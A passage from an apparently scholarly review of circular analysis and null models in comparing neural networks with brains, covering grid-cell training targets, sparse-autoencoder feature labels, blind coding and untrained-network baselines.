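The researcher can avoid this problem by making the selection on one part of the data and testing it on another, as Mehta and Bonner did when they picked each network's best layer. The two parts have to be independent, so neighbouring sentences from one passage should not be split between them. If there are too few data to split, the researcher can repeatedly shuffle the theory's predictions among the stimuli, pick the ten best units again and recalculate the score. In the example, the shuffled versions would also score about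 0.82, so the original result would no longer look impressive.

### Grid cells and the choice of target

Splitting the data doesn't help if the researcher has trained the theory's pattern into the network. The best-documented dispute about this concerns grid cells, neurons in a brain region called the medial entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires when an animal is at any of many places, which form a regular hexagonal lattice across the floor it is exploring. Grid cells seem to help with path integration, keeping track of one's position by adding up one's movements.

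In 2018, two groups reported grid-like units in networks trained to path integrate. One group, Banino and colleagues, wrote in *Nature* that such representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, found that one group's grids were square and the other's were no more grid-like than smoothed noise. Their own networks produced regular hexagonal grids. If learning to path integrate does lead to hexagonal grids, that would help explain why so many animals evolved grid cells.

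The training works as follows. At each moment the network receives the simulated animal's velocity, and it has to report the animal's position. The researchers must decide what form the report takes. It could be a pair of coordinates, or it could be the activity of a set of artificial place cells, modelled on neurons in the hippocampus that fire at particular locations. Each artificial place cell has a centre and is most active when the animal is there. Sorscher and colleagues used place cells that were also suppressed in a ring around the centre. Such a target is a narrow bump minus a wide one:

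target = A exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²) − B exp(−d² ÷ 2τ²)

Here d is the animal's distance from the centre, σ and τ are the widths of the two bumps, and A and B are their heights.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to path integrate, varying the architecture, the target and many other settings. Most learned to report their position within ten centimetres, but few had any grid-like units. This was despite the researchers concentrating their search on settings that had worked before and counting a network as a possible success if even one unit passed the threshold. Grids appeared with one particular version of the ringed target, called a difference of softmaxes, in which the code normalises each bump before subtracting. They did not appear when the target was a pair of coordinates or a set of plain bumps.

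The earlier papers described a different formula, with two bumps of equal height. Schaeffer and colleagues got no grids with that formula. They then tried 1,086 runs with other heights close to the ones the theory favoured. One run did better than the difference of softmaxes, but two runs with identical settings and different random starting points did poorly. Grids also disappeared when the artificial place cells varied in size and had several centres each, as real ones do. The networks still tracked their position just as well.

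A little mathematics shows why the ring matters. A plain bump has no preferred wavelength, but a narrow bump minus a wide one does. If the two bumps have the same total volume, the wavelength is

2π ÷ √[4 ln(τ ÷ σ) ÷ (τ² − σ²)]

With widths of 12 and 24 centimetres, the wavelength is about 78 centimetres. Doubling both widths doubles it to about 157. A network that must reproduce these targets efficiently will favour waves of that length, and three such waves 60 degrees apart add up to a hexagonal lattice. The researcher's choice of widths therefore largely determines the grid's spacing, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that the spacing grew with the width.

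Sorscher and colleagues had already worked out much of this. Their theory explains the lattices by the wave structure of the target. They showed that a simple network that doesn't path integrate also learns hexagons from ringed place cells if its weights can't be negative. They and their critics disagreed mainly about what to conclude from these results.

Sorscher, Ganguli and colleagues also wrote a direct reply, which Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) describe and answer in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. By the critics' account, Sorscher's group took the criticism as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning and said that existing theory already covered the critics' results. The group also said that plain bumps could produce grids with the right settings, and provided new code to show this. The critics found that the code produced square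 lattices and used a different architecture, which switched off half of the relevant units at random during training. When they switched off fewer units, the lattices vanished and path integration was unaffected. The reply had also shown that grids survived changes in the target's width, but only between 11 and 13 centimetres. Between 8 and 20 centimetres, the critics found that grids appeared at some widths and not at others.

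The critics complained more about presentation than tuning. In the first highlight of their 2023 paper, Sorscher and colleagues attribute the hexagons to path integration and nonnegative firing, without mentioning the target. They do list the ringed outputs as essential in the short summary on the same page, and describe them in the discussion as a biological constraint. A reader of the whole paper could learn what the result depended on, but many people probably remember only the highlight.

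In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the dispute. They don't think the tuning rules out the theory, since the brain could use those settings. They are more worried by the ringed place cells, because recordings from the hippocampus fit plain bumps better. But their review also shows that path integration affects the result. Networks that learn ringed place cells without path integrating produce hexagons in two orientations, 30 degrees apart. Networks that also path integrate produce a single orientation, as neighbouring grid cells of the same spacing do in a real brain. Nobody had written that alignment into the target, so it is much better evidence for the theory than the hexagons.

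It's less clear whether the networks use their grid cells. Sorscher and colleagues found that removing the most grid-like units damaged path integration and removing the least grid-like ones did little harm. Dorrell and Whittington cite two later studies of similar networks that could path integrate without their grid cells, relying on units with striped maps instead.

The review concludes that grid cells make sense as an efficient code for position that also supports path integration. Several kinds of network now support this, though the reviewers have a stake in the answer. Real animals have several sets of grid cells with different spacings, and the reviewers know of only two models that produce this as the best solution. Both use an objective the reviewers proposed. Schaeffer and colleagues built one of the two, so the critics now accept that networks can develop grid cells under the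 right constraints. Those constraints need the same scrutiny as the ringed place cells.

Predicting brain recordings would not have settled the argument. Sorscher and colleagues tested how well various sets of maps predicted 778 neurons recorded in rats. Their trained network predicted them almost as well as another rat's neurons did, but random maps with the same averages and correlations as the real ones also did almost as well.

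Researchers can check for this kind of circularity by trying different targets on the same task, then keeping the target but removing the task. If the pattern changes to follow the target, they put it there themselves. It is a finding if it appears with any reasonable target and disappears when the task is removed.

### Inputs written by hand

The same problem arises when a researcher writes a program's inputs. In *High-level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) criticised two well-known programs on these grounds. BACON was meant to model scientific discovery and could find laws such as Kepler's in tables of numbers. The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) was meant to model analogy.

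In passages that Harkness reproduces in *Salient Sentence Summary*, the critics thought BACON's programmers had benefited from hindsight. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them, whereas BACON received the relevant numbers in a neat form. The critics made a similar complaint about SME, a program that compares two descriptions written as lists of statements. Suppose a researcher writes that the sun attracts the planets and that the nucleus attracts the electrons. SME can match the two statements because both contain the relation "attracts". If the researcher had written "holds" in one of them, SME would have needed extra steps to find the match, so part of the analogy between atom and solar system comes from the researcher's choice of words.

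Forbus and Gentner, who helped develop SME, replied with two colleagues in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (1998). They say that SME's inputs also contain irrelevant facts and misleading matches, so the program has to choose among many possible analogies. They add that other programs produced some of the inputs for their own tasks. In one case, a program called PHINEAS had to explain why a hot brick cools in cold water, but had no information about heat. It retrieved an example of liquid flowing until two pressures were equal, used SME to match pressure to temperature, and proposed a new process that amounts to heat flow.

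This is a good answer to the charge that people tailor each input to get the analogy they want. It's a weaker answer to the more general worry that a researcher's theory shapes the descriptions, because one of the programs that supplied them to PHINEAS implements Forbus's own theory of physical processes. Liquid and heat may match readily because that theory describes them in the same terms. A stricter test would use descriptions by people who don't know which analogy the researcher hopes for, and would report how often the program found the analogy.

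### When building the theory in is legitimate

Researchers can build a theory into a network on purpose to test whether its mechanism would work if it existed. Burak and Fiete's *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) did this with a network wired by hand. The network receives signals about a rat's speed and heading, and its connections push a pattern of activity across a sheet of model neurons as the rat moves. It tracked position accurately, and its neurons fired in grids. The paper shows that the proposed wiring could track position and suggests experiments to find out whether the brain works that way. It doesn't present the grids as a surprise, so it is consistent with the criticism of the trained networks that Fiete later co-wrote.

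Experiments have since supported models of this kind. The models predict that pairs of grid cells keep the same relationship to each other when the animal changes environment or behaviour, and recordings confirmed this. They also require connections from direction-sensitive grid cells to be shifted in the direction of movement, and Dorrell and Whittington report that measured connections match. Neither result explains why the brain uses hexagons. As Sorscher and colleagues point out, a modeller who assumes the pattern can't also show that it is the best solution to a problem.

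### Names that assume the theory

A researcher who has neither selected units nor designed targets can still bring in the theory by naming things after it. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues for using "wishful mnemonics", which Paine (2009) explains as names for what a programmer would like a program to do, in a blog post named after McDermott's paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. McDermott wrote that a programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". He advised giving the procedure a meaningless code name and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood anything.

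In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) extends the point to tests. Researchers named benchmarks after skills such as reading, and when programs beat people on a reading benchmark, journalists wrote headlines claiming that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Definitions can have the same effect as names. The proposal that language models have a global workspace defines the workspace's contents, the "J-space", by what a model can report, so we should expect a model to be able to report them.

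Sparse autoencoders have made naming a large-scale activity. These networks learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, chosen from many thousands. Each feature then needs a label describing what it responds to. Usually a language model writes the label, based on the texts that activate the feature most.

Many of these labels are poor. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) reports an inspection of 200 randomly chosen features from one layer of Google's Gemma 3 model. For 155 of them, the texts that activated the feature most had no clear theme. Of the other 45, only 23 had an accurate label, which is 11.5% of the sample. This was a single autoencoder with an unusually large number of features, and others may do better. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also found bad labels. The researchers trained a model to explain features and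 looked at 100 explanations that had scored zero against the existing labels. They blamed the existing label in 43.5% of these cases. That isn't an error rate for labels in general, because they looked only at failures.

Labels written by people have a different weakness, which is that they are often too general to tell features apart. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 101 features were all called "plural nouns". Nearly three quarters of the labels were three words or shorter. Such a label may be true of a feature without showing how it differs from others with the same label. It also makes it easy for researchers to read their theory into the data, since a feature called "planning" might respond to timetables, to the future tense or to the word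 "plan".

Human effort does improve labels. In *DECODE* (2026), three experts sorted features into five diagnostic categories, such as "missed syntax", and a program extended their decisions to the features they hadn't examined. Replacing the program's decisions with another expert's own changed 259 labels, for a net gain of 158 correct ones. Taking a vote on features that more than one expert had examined added only nine more correct labels, but there were 33 such features.

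A label is more convincing if people can use it to make predictions. For *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of features in a medical search system and predicted whether each feature would respond to a given passage. Their averaged judgements were right for 27 of 30 passages. The test was sound, but the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so we can't tell how well the experts would have done on ordinary ones. A random sample of all the features would have avoided this problem.

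### Coding without knowing the answer

Blind coding is the best protection against wishful labels. Suppose a theory says that a certain layer of a language model contains features for planning. The researcher first writes down what would count as fitting the theory, then mixes 100 of the layer's features with 100 decoys, such as random directions in the layer's activations. Two coders, who don't know which items are real, read the texts that most strongly activate each item and mark the item "fits" or "doesn't fit".

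Suppose the coders agree on 80 of the 100 real features, and each of them says "fits" 70 times. They must then have agreed on "fits" for 60 features and on "doesn't fit" for 20. An agreement of 80% sounds high, but two people who each said "fits" 70% of the time at random would agree fairly often too:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the coders covered:

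κ = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these coders agree moderately well. The criteria may need tightening before anyone relies on them.

Even a perfect kappa wouldn't show that the coders were right, because two people who have absorbed the same theory can make the same mistakes. The decoys test for this. Suppose both coders judged that 45 of the 100 decoys also fit the theory. A paper without decoys would report that 60% of the layer's features fit, but the evidence for the theory is the difference of 15 percentage points between features and decoys. With only 100 items of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 1 point to 29.

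The decoys also need to be hard to spot. If random directions produce obviously jumbled texts, the coders will easily reject them, and the difference will look bigger than it should. Features from an autoencoder trained on a random network are a harder comparison because they can look meaningful too.

### New names for known facts

Blind coders can confirm that a pattern is real, but the theory's name for it may still add nothing to what researchers already knew. Rubinov calls this a circular analysis of knowledge, as opposed to the circular analyses of noise that Kriegeskorte and colleagues described. One of Rubinov's examples is an invented property called "cosmicity", the degree to which a system resembles the universe. Brains have a lot of it because, like the universe, they consist of billions of nested, interacting parts. If researchers compared a brain with a network that lacks the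 brain's known structure, they would find that the brain's cosmicity is highly significant, but they would learn nothing new about brains.

Rubinov argues that several celebrated findings about brain networks have this problem. One is that highly connected regions form a "club" with many links among themselves, which some researchers have proposed as the basis of a global workspace. In Rubinov's view, these clubs follow from two facts already known about the brain, that its connections form clusters and that some regions have far more connections than others.

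A small artificial example shows how the choice of comparison decides the result. Rubinov built a network resembling the cortex and measured a made-up property, a "controllable core", which came to 3.02. The median was 2.72 in random networks with the same number of connections per region but no clusters, a significant difference (p < 0.01). In random networks that also had the clusters, the median was 3.00 and the difference was not significant (p = 0.36), so a paper that reported only the first comparison would have presented the controllable core as a discovery.

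Rubinov then checked network-neuroscience studies from ten journals over five years and judged that 56% contained at least one analysis of this kind. Extrapolating to the whole field gives more than 3,000 studies in a decade. The estimate is rough and depends on Rubinov's view of what the field already knew, which other neuroscientists could dispute. In some of those studies, the circular analysis may have been peripheral to the main result. A redundant description can still be useful if it makes a known pattern easier to think about. But a researcher who calls a set of features a "planner" or a "workspace" should be able to name something the features do that we would not have expected from their known properties, such as responding to particular words or positions in a text.

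## Null models: what a match has to beat

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to work out what emotion each person was feeling (*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*). They then used a standard analysis to compare each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 showed a significant difference (p < 0.001), including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

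At a threshold of 0.001, a voxel containing only noise has a one in a thousand chance of passing, so we should expect about eight false positives among 8,064 voxels. These tend to cluster because neighbouring voxels share noise. The simplest correction is to divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.000006. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict corrections, and no voxel passed either, even when they relaxed the thresholds.

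All the major software packages already offered corrections for multiple tests, but many researchers didn't use them. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues counted how many fMRI studies from 2008 did. They found corrections in 193 of 260 papers in *NeuroImage*, 60% to 75% of papers in four other journals, and 9 of 42 posters at one conference session. Bennett said in Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People* that his team's poster was meant to encourage the minority who reported uncorrected statistics to change.

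The salmon's activity disappeared when the team used the routine correction, though the study is sometimes cited as proof that fMRI can find activity in anything. The correction doesn't fix other errors, such as choosing voxels and testing them on the same data. The salmon is also a null model only for noise. If a living person's visual cortex responds more than the salmon's did, we can conclude that the response isn't scanner noise, but it could still be a response to the screen getting brighter rather than to emotion. Ruling that out would take a different comparison, such as equally bright photographs of people with neutral expressions.

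### Dead salmons in language models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" to mean any case in which researchers run a full analysis on a system they know lacks the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. Its simplest example is a copy of BERT with random weights. When the copy processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in its activations correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive. As with the salmon, correcting for the number of tests would remove these results.

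Probe results are harder to interpret. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations. The paper reports training probes to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using every layer of the real BERT and of 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the real BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. Even with random weights, the activations differ for "terrible" and "wonderful", and a probe can use that difference.

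The test behind this comparison is easy to run. If B is the number of random copies, then

p = (1 + the number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) ÷ (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 copies match or beat the real network, p is 8/101, or about 0.08. The lowest possible p is 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100.

In the paper's repeat of the test with parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already in the words and remains after they pass through random layers. The comparison with random copies measures what the trained network adds to its input, which is usually the subject of a claim about the network's internals.

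Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed another control for probes, in which each word gets an arbitrary label that it keeps wherever it appears, so "dog" might always be a 3. No language model would have learned these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. Rahbar (2026) concludes in *The Score Is Not the Structure* that we can't interpret a probe's accuracy until we know how well the same probe does on structure it should not find. Suppose a large probe gets 97% on parts of speech and 92% on arbitrary labels, while a small one gets 95% and 70%. The small probe provides better evidence, although it scores lower on parts of speech.

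### What each null model rules out

The table lists seven common null models. If a network clearly beats one of them, the explanation in the last column of that row can't fully account for the network's score.

| Null model | What it holds fixed | What it breaks | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled stimulus labels | Both sets of responses and the sizes of both tables | The pairing of responses with stimuli | Chance, or a measure that gives high scores to any two tables of that size |
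| Untrained network of the same architecture | The stimuli, the wiring and the number of units | Everything the network learned | The architecture passes on differences that are already in the input |
| Simple stimulus features | Properties such as sentence length or brightness | All other information about the stimuli | The network tracks only those properties |
| Surrogate data with the same autocorrelation or spectrum | How smoothly the signal changes over time | The signal's timing relative to the stimuli | Two slowly drifting signals happen to line up |
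| Static word embeddings (one fixed list of numbers per word) | Which words occur and roughly what they mean | Word order and context | Word meanings alone produce the match |
| A different trained network | The architecture and the style of training | The particular subject matter it learned | Any trained network would do as well |
| A rival theory with equally many adjustable parts | The flexibility of the fit | The theory's specific content | Any theory that flexible would fit |

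The surrogate data deal with a problem that ordinary significance tests miss. Suppose a researcher correlates one unit's activation with one voxel's response over 1,000 scans, and both signals change slowly, so that each value correlates at 0.9 with the one before it. The 1,000 scans then contain far fewer than 1,000 independent observations. If a and b are the two signals' correlations with their own previous values, the effective number is roughly

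n × (1 − ab) ÷ (1 + ab) = 1,000 × 0.19 ÷ 1.81 ≈ 105

A correlation of 0.15 would be almost five standard deviations from zero with 1,000 independent observations, but is only about one and a half with 105. To make surrogates, a researcher can shift the whole signal by a minute or so and wrap the end round to the beginning, or split the signal into waves, keep each wave's strength and randomise its timing. Both methods preserve the slow drift and destroy any real link with the other signal.

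The last row of the table matters most for psychological theories. If a planning model with five adjustable parameters fits people's choices in the two-step task better than a habit model with two, it may do so only because the extra parameters make it more flexible. A habit model with five would be a fairer comparison.

### Untrained networks that predict the brain

Untrained networks have complicated these comparisons for years because they often score above zero. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* tested 32 language-model architectures at many stages of training. With random weights, their correlations averaged 0.019 with fMRI recordings and 0.018 with MEG recordings. Both were statistically significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶), but a correlation of 0.019 accounts for less than 0.04% of the variation. The scores rose as the networks got better at predicting words,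 so most of the match came from training.

In other studies, untrained models scored high enough that some researchers suggested the architecture of modern language models is itself brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues found a simpler explanation for untrained GPT2-XL's scores on the passage data. Each unit applies a function to its total input that turns inputs averaging zero into outputs with a positive average. If a unit's output averages 0.3 per word, then adding up the words of a sentence gives about 1.5 for five words and 3 for ten, so the sum reflects sentence length even though the network has learned nothing. GPT-2 also adds a set of numbers to each word according to its position in the text. These numbers are random before training but the same for every passage, so sentences at the same point in different passages get similar activations.

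Sentence length and position on their own predicted the recordings better than any combination that included the untrained network. Adding the network significantly improved prediction in fewer than 2% of voxels, below the roughly 5% expected by chance, and in none after correction for multiple tests.

An untrained network's score can also depend on how its random weights are drawn. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* compared two untrained versions of GPT-2 that differed only in this respect. The version with the default settings of a popular software library predicted the fMRI recordings well above chance. The other, with every weight drawn from the same narrow bell curve, scored about zero (p = 0.14). A trained network could therefore beat the second null by much more than the first. Hadidi and colleagues list this study among those that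 shuffled neighbouring sentences between training and test sets, which may have helped the first version.

The null model should also be the same size as the trained network. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025) found that larger untrained models predicted reading times and brain recordings better than smaller ones on several datasets, because they gave the regression more numbers to use. When the researchers subtracted the untrained scores from the trained ones, they found that in two fMRI datasets and one eye-movement dataset, the contribution of training shrank towards zero as models grew.

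In vision, an untrained network can match the brain better than a trained one. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared image networks with people's fMRI responses by RSA. In the visual area V1, the untrained network scored 0.053 and the normally trained one 0.022. The researchers checked whether a difference in how the two networks rescale their activations could explain this, and the untrained network still scored higher in all five repetitions. Both scores are tiny. V1 responds largely to local edges and contrasts, and a network that combines small neighbouring patches of an image will pass on much of that information before any training. A trained network's match with V1 is therefore weak evidence that training made it brain-like.

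A model that beats an untrained network might still match the brain no better than any other trained network would. Parra tested this with three networks that had learned to fill in gaps in protein sequences, much as some language models learn to fill in missing words. They scored 0.03 or less on the brain recordings, while the weakest text-trained model scored 0.23. This rules out the training task alone as the source of the match. It is a fairly easy null to beat, though, because a network trained only on proteins cannot have learned what any English word means.

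Computer code is a closer comparison because it has nested structure, long-range dependencies and a lot of English. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares five models trained on simple stories with 20 trained on code, and attributes the brain-like geometry to natural language. The researchers committed in advance to using each model's average score over all twelve layers, to avoid picking a favorable layer.

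### Readable features from random networks

Automated interpretability scores for sparse autoencoders can fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had a language model describe what each feature responded to, then measured how well each description identified the words that activated the feature.

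In many settings, particularly with the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave the network new random numbers every time a word appeared, so that "dog" was never the same input twice. Consistent input was apparently enough to produce features that a language model could describe.

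In the random networks, however, most features responded to only one word or a handful, in both early and late layers. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they represented something more abstract. So the trained networks did contain something extra that the usual score didn't detect. A researcher who claims to have found a "planning" feature should show that it responds to planning described in many different words, since even a random network can have a feature that responds to the word "plan".

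In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept a trained language model and fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using features to edit the model's answers.

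A score of 0.90 is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts when an autoencoder with little freedom to find them scores 0.87. But I wouldn't conclude that trained features are no better than random ones, because the restricted versions could still learn. One let each feature's direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction at that limit has 36% of its squared length in new, learned components (1 − 0.8²), and those could be what makes the feature useful. The other versions still learned whatever the researchers hadn't frozen.

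### Training a model to match a brain that isn't there

In a paper from October 2026, Rahbar asks how much of a similarity score remains when the similarity is removed. In the main experiment, Rahbar took Pythia models of three sizes and trained them further on 627 sentences that people had read in a scanner. The training objective combined predicting words with making the geometry of one layer resemble the geometry of the brain responses, as measured by CKA. For the smallest model, this raised the CKA with the brain data from 0.095 to 0.337. The brain responses of two halves of the participants had a CKA of about 0.54 with each other, so the model seemed to have reached 62% of what was attainable.

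Rahbar then trained the same models towards two false targets. One was the real brain data with the sentences shuffled, so that each sentence was paired with another sentence's brain response. The other was random noise of the same dimensions. Both kinds of model scored about 0.31 against the real brain data. Across the three sizes, models trained on false targets scored between 83% and 92% as high as models trained on the real data.

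The remainder, which came from the brain data themselves, was 0.028 for the smallest model and 0.068 and 0.064 for the larger ones. These differences are small, at 5% to 13% of the ceiling, but reliable (p < 0.01 at every model size).

Part of the explanation lies in the measure. Rahbar had compressed the brain data to 128 dimensions, and a shuffled copy of these compressed data had a CKA of 0.204 with the original, with no language model involved. Repeating this with 32, 64 and 256 dimensions gave 0.051, 0.102 and 0.409. All four values are very close to

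k ÷ n

where k is the number of dimensions and n is the number of sentences. The reason is similar to what happens when two people each pick 128 of the 627 sentences at random: on average, 128/627 of one person's picks, or about 20%, will also be among the other's. Anyone can therefore calculate this figure before training a model, and Rahbar recommends reporting it beside the score.

Rahbar warns against subtracting the 0.204 from every score and treating the remainder as real. The untrained-to-match model scored 0.095, so subtraction would give it a similarity of −0.109, which makes no sense. The brain-trained model would be left with 0.133, nearly five times what the brain data actually contributed. The 0.204 comes from comparing two targets built in the same way, so it isn't a floor for a language model's activations, which are built differently. A model trained on real brain data should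 be compared with one trained identically on false brain data. The ceiling of 0.54 also comes from comparing two tables built in the same way, so it includes some of this automatic overlap.

The extra similarity brought no detectable benefit on a test of English grammar. The smallest model scored 74.5% with brain training and 74.1% without it, while the shuffled and noise versions scored 74.2% and 73.6%. None of these differed significantly from the brain-trained version, and the data rule out a gain over ordinary training of more than about 1.4 points. Rahbar measured similarity on the training sentences themselves, so it is unknown whether the match would extend to new ones. The experiment also used only one brain dataset, and averaging over each sentence's words may have discarded information about grammar.

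Rahbar's other experiment shows two more ways a null can go wrong. A multilingual model read sentences in 17 languages, and a probe learned to detect subject-verb agreement errors. Probes trained on one language did worse on languages with more distant grammar (r = −0.66), which may be evidence that similar languages share structure. In Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, four of the five most distant languages in the sample, probes did no better than guessing even on the language they were trained on. Leaving out these four weakened the correlation to −0.47. The failed probes may have exaggerated the original correlation, or the correlation may have weakened because the remaining languages differ less. Rahbar concludes that these data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

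The 17 languages also make 272 ordered pairs. The effect of pushing the model's activations in a direction taken from another language seemed to fade with distance (p = 0.0006) when Rahbar counted the pairs as independent, but shuffling the languages gave p = 0.155. Counting the pairs as independent is the same mistake as shuffling the distances in RSA when only the stimuli are independent.

### Are large models converging?

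Null models have also changed a debate about whether neural networks are becoming more alike. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models improve, even image models and text models converge on one shared representation of reality. They called this the "Platonic representation hypothesis", and part of their evidence was that more capable models resembled each other more.

More capable models are usually also wider and deeper, and either can raise a similarity score on its own. Width matters because some measures, such as CKA, can give high scores to any two tables of responses with many units and few stimuli. Depth matters because researchers often report the best-matching pair of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 possible pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. If every pair's score were independent noise, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the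 average, and the best of 2,304 about 3.5. Layers within a network resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it still favours deep networks.

Null calibration corrects for this by repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers, after shuffling which stimulus goes with which row. Suppose two small networks score 0.30 and their shuffled versions average 0.12, while two large ones score 0.50 and their shuffled versions average 0.45. The raw scores suggest that large networks are more alike. But if we rescale each score so that 0 is the shuffled average and 1 is a perfect match,

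(0.30 − 0.12) ÷ (1 − 0.12) ≈ 0.20 and (0.50 − 0.45) ÷ (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.09

then the small networks come out ahead. This does involve subtracting a baseline, but the baseline comes from the same two networks and the same search, with only the pairing broken. Rahbar's 0.204 came from a different kind of comparison. Even a calibrated score is better for testing and ranking than as a literal percentage of shared structure.

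When Gröger and colleagues applied a calibration of this kind in 2026, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The match in which items are each other's nearest neighbours remained, even between image and text models. For example, two models may both place a wolf among the things most like a dog but differ in how far they place a dog from a spoon. This result counts against the strongest form of the hypothesis but leaves it some support.

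### When the training text contains the theory

A language model's training text is full of descriptions of how people think, feel and behave, including textbooks in which psychologists set out their theories. A model could therefore show a pattern that a theory predicts either because it works as the theory describes or because it learned the pattern from those descriptions. Comparing it with an untrained network can't separate these explanations, because the untrained network hasn't learned from any text.

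Place names show how much of a match can come from patterns in the text. Earlier work had found that a probe could read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations, and some people took this as a sign that the model has an internal map of the world. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reran a test of this kind on a small Pythia model. The model's word embeddings, its numbers for each word before any context, accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates (R² ≈ 0.45). Texts that mention Lyon tend to mention Paris too, so places that are close on a map get similar embeddings.

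The researchers then kept the learned embeddings and randomised everything after them, 100 times. By the last layer, R² had fallen to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers did significantly better, so its later processing does add something. But the case for a map depends on how much those layers improve on both the embeddings and the randomised versions. Someone who compared the final layers only with guessing would have credited the later processing with a great deal that was already in the embeddings.

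The same reasoning applies to emotion. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that its model Claude has internal representations of emotion concepts, and that these influence what it does. Suppose these representations are arranged as people arrange emotions, with joy near delight and far from grief. People write about joy and delight in similar sentences, so static word embeddings would probably give a similar arrangement. The first check is therefore whether the model matches human ratings better than the embeddings do. Evidence that the representations influence behavior needs other baselines. If adding a "desperation" pattern to the model's activations makes it behave recklessly, adding a random pattern of the same size or a pattern for an unemotional concept should not. Rahbar's results illustrate why this matters, because the random patterns also tended to have more effect in the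 more unusual languages, although that trend wasn't significant.

Those baselines would support the claim that the model represents emotion concepts and uses them. Training on human writing doesn't confound that claim, since it's how the model got the concepts, but it does confound the further claim that the model has a process like human emotion. Novels describe what desperate people do, and a model that had only learned this would also write more recklessly when someone turned up its representation of desperation.

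A suitable null for the stronger claim would be a model that had read the same descriptions but lacked the process. Nobody knows how to build one, but researchers have partial substitutes. They can ask other models to forecast the result, as Schulz and Scheuber did with the anxiety questionnaire. They can also train a small model on text with all mention of the theory removed, though ordinary stories would still contain much of the behaviour the theory describes. Or they can test a consequence of the theory that nobody has written about, preferably one about the model's activations, because the training text doesn't describe those.

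### Nulls that are too weak, and nulls that remove the effect

A weak null model leaves out something we already know about the system. In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov calls these strawman models and recommends benchmark models instead, which include every established fact about the system and are otherwise as random as possible. In the controllable-core example, the benchmark was the random networks that also had clusters. Rubinov compares such a test to a drug trial, in which the control group should resemble the treated group in everything except the drug. But a drug trial can also show what caused the outcome, while beating a benchmark shows only that the new property isn't a restatement of known ones.

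A benchmark for comparing language models with brains would include at least the length and position of sentences, how the recordings drift over time, and the meanings of individual words. Many published matches beat only shuffled labels or an untrained network. According to Rubinov, neuroscientists don't yet have a proper benchmark for vision, although they agree on many of the facts it should contain.

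The opposite mistake is to use a null model that shares the property said to explain the match. Suppose a researcher claims that a language model matches the brain because both represent what words mean. Static word embeddings would be the wrong null, since they also represent word meanings and should match the brain about as well if the claim is true. They are the right null for the claim that the model matches the brain because both combine words in context, which static embeddings don't do.

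*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* required a model's real activations to beat the best of eight kinds of severe control, and none of its 414 comparisons passed. Some of these controls remove any link with language, such as random features with the same number of dimensions or real activations shifted in time. Others preserve much of the original information. Shuffling word order keeps the same words, and swapping layer labels replaces the tested layer with another from the same model, where neighbouring layers often contain much the same information. Losing to another layer counts against a claim about the tested layer, but hardly against the claim that the model resembles the brain.

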